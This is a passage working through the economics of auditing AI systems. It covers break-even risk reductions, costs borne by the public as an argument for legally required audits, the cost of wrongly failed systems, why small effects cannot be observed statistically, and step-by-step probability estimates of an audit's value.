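Suppose an audit costs $1 million and could help a company avoid an accident that would cause $1 billion in losses. The audit breaks even if it reduces the chance of that accident by

$1 million / $1 billion = 0.001

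or 0.1 percentage points. Reducing the chance from 1% to 0.9% would be enough. A $5 million audit would have to reduce it by 0.5 percentage points. For an ordinary product whose failure could cause at most $2 million in losses, a $50,000 assessment would have to reduce the chance by 2.5 percentage points.

The company may see the same audit as a bad investment. If it expects to pay only $50 million of the $1 billion, with the public bearing the rest, the audit has to cut the risk by two percentage points for the company to break even. This is an argument for requiring some audits by law.

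The fee may also be the smaller part of the cost. If the auditor wrongly fails 5% of sound systems, and each error causes a delay that costs $40 million, these errors add an average of $2 million to the cost of auditing a sound system. Including the fee, the audit then costs $3 million and needs to reduce the risk by 0.3 percentage points to be worth it. A cheap test can therefore cost more overall than a careful one if it often blocks good products.

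A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a major accident is almost impossible to observe. Suppose the chance is 1% without audits and 0.9% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference statistically, researchers would need data from about 150,000 company-years with audits and as many without. The six companies in the White House accord would take 25,000 years to provide either set of data. Companies that volunteer for audits may also be more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison could overstate the audits' effect.

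Auditors can instead estimate the probability of each step by which an audit might prevent an accident. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a company has a fault that would cause the $1 billion loss. The auditor has a 30% chance of finding a fault that the company would otherwise have missed, and the company then has a 50% chance of fixing it in time. The audit therefore reduces the chance of the loss by 0.3 percentage points, which makes the $1 million audit worth $3 million. If the chances of finding and fixing the fault are each only 20%, the reduction is 0.08 percentage points, and the audit is worth $800,000, less than its fee.

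Some of these estimates are easier to improve than others. Planted faults can show how often auditors find a known kind of problem, and company records can show how often engineers fix what auditors report. The chance that a catastrophic fault exists and the size of the loss are mostly matters of judgement.

The calculation also leaves out how people react to certification. A company that expects an audit may fix problems beforehand, which Brundage and colleagues count as a benefit. But if hospitals start using a model for riskier work because it has a certificate, some of the reduction in risk disappears.
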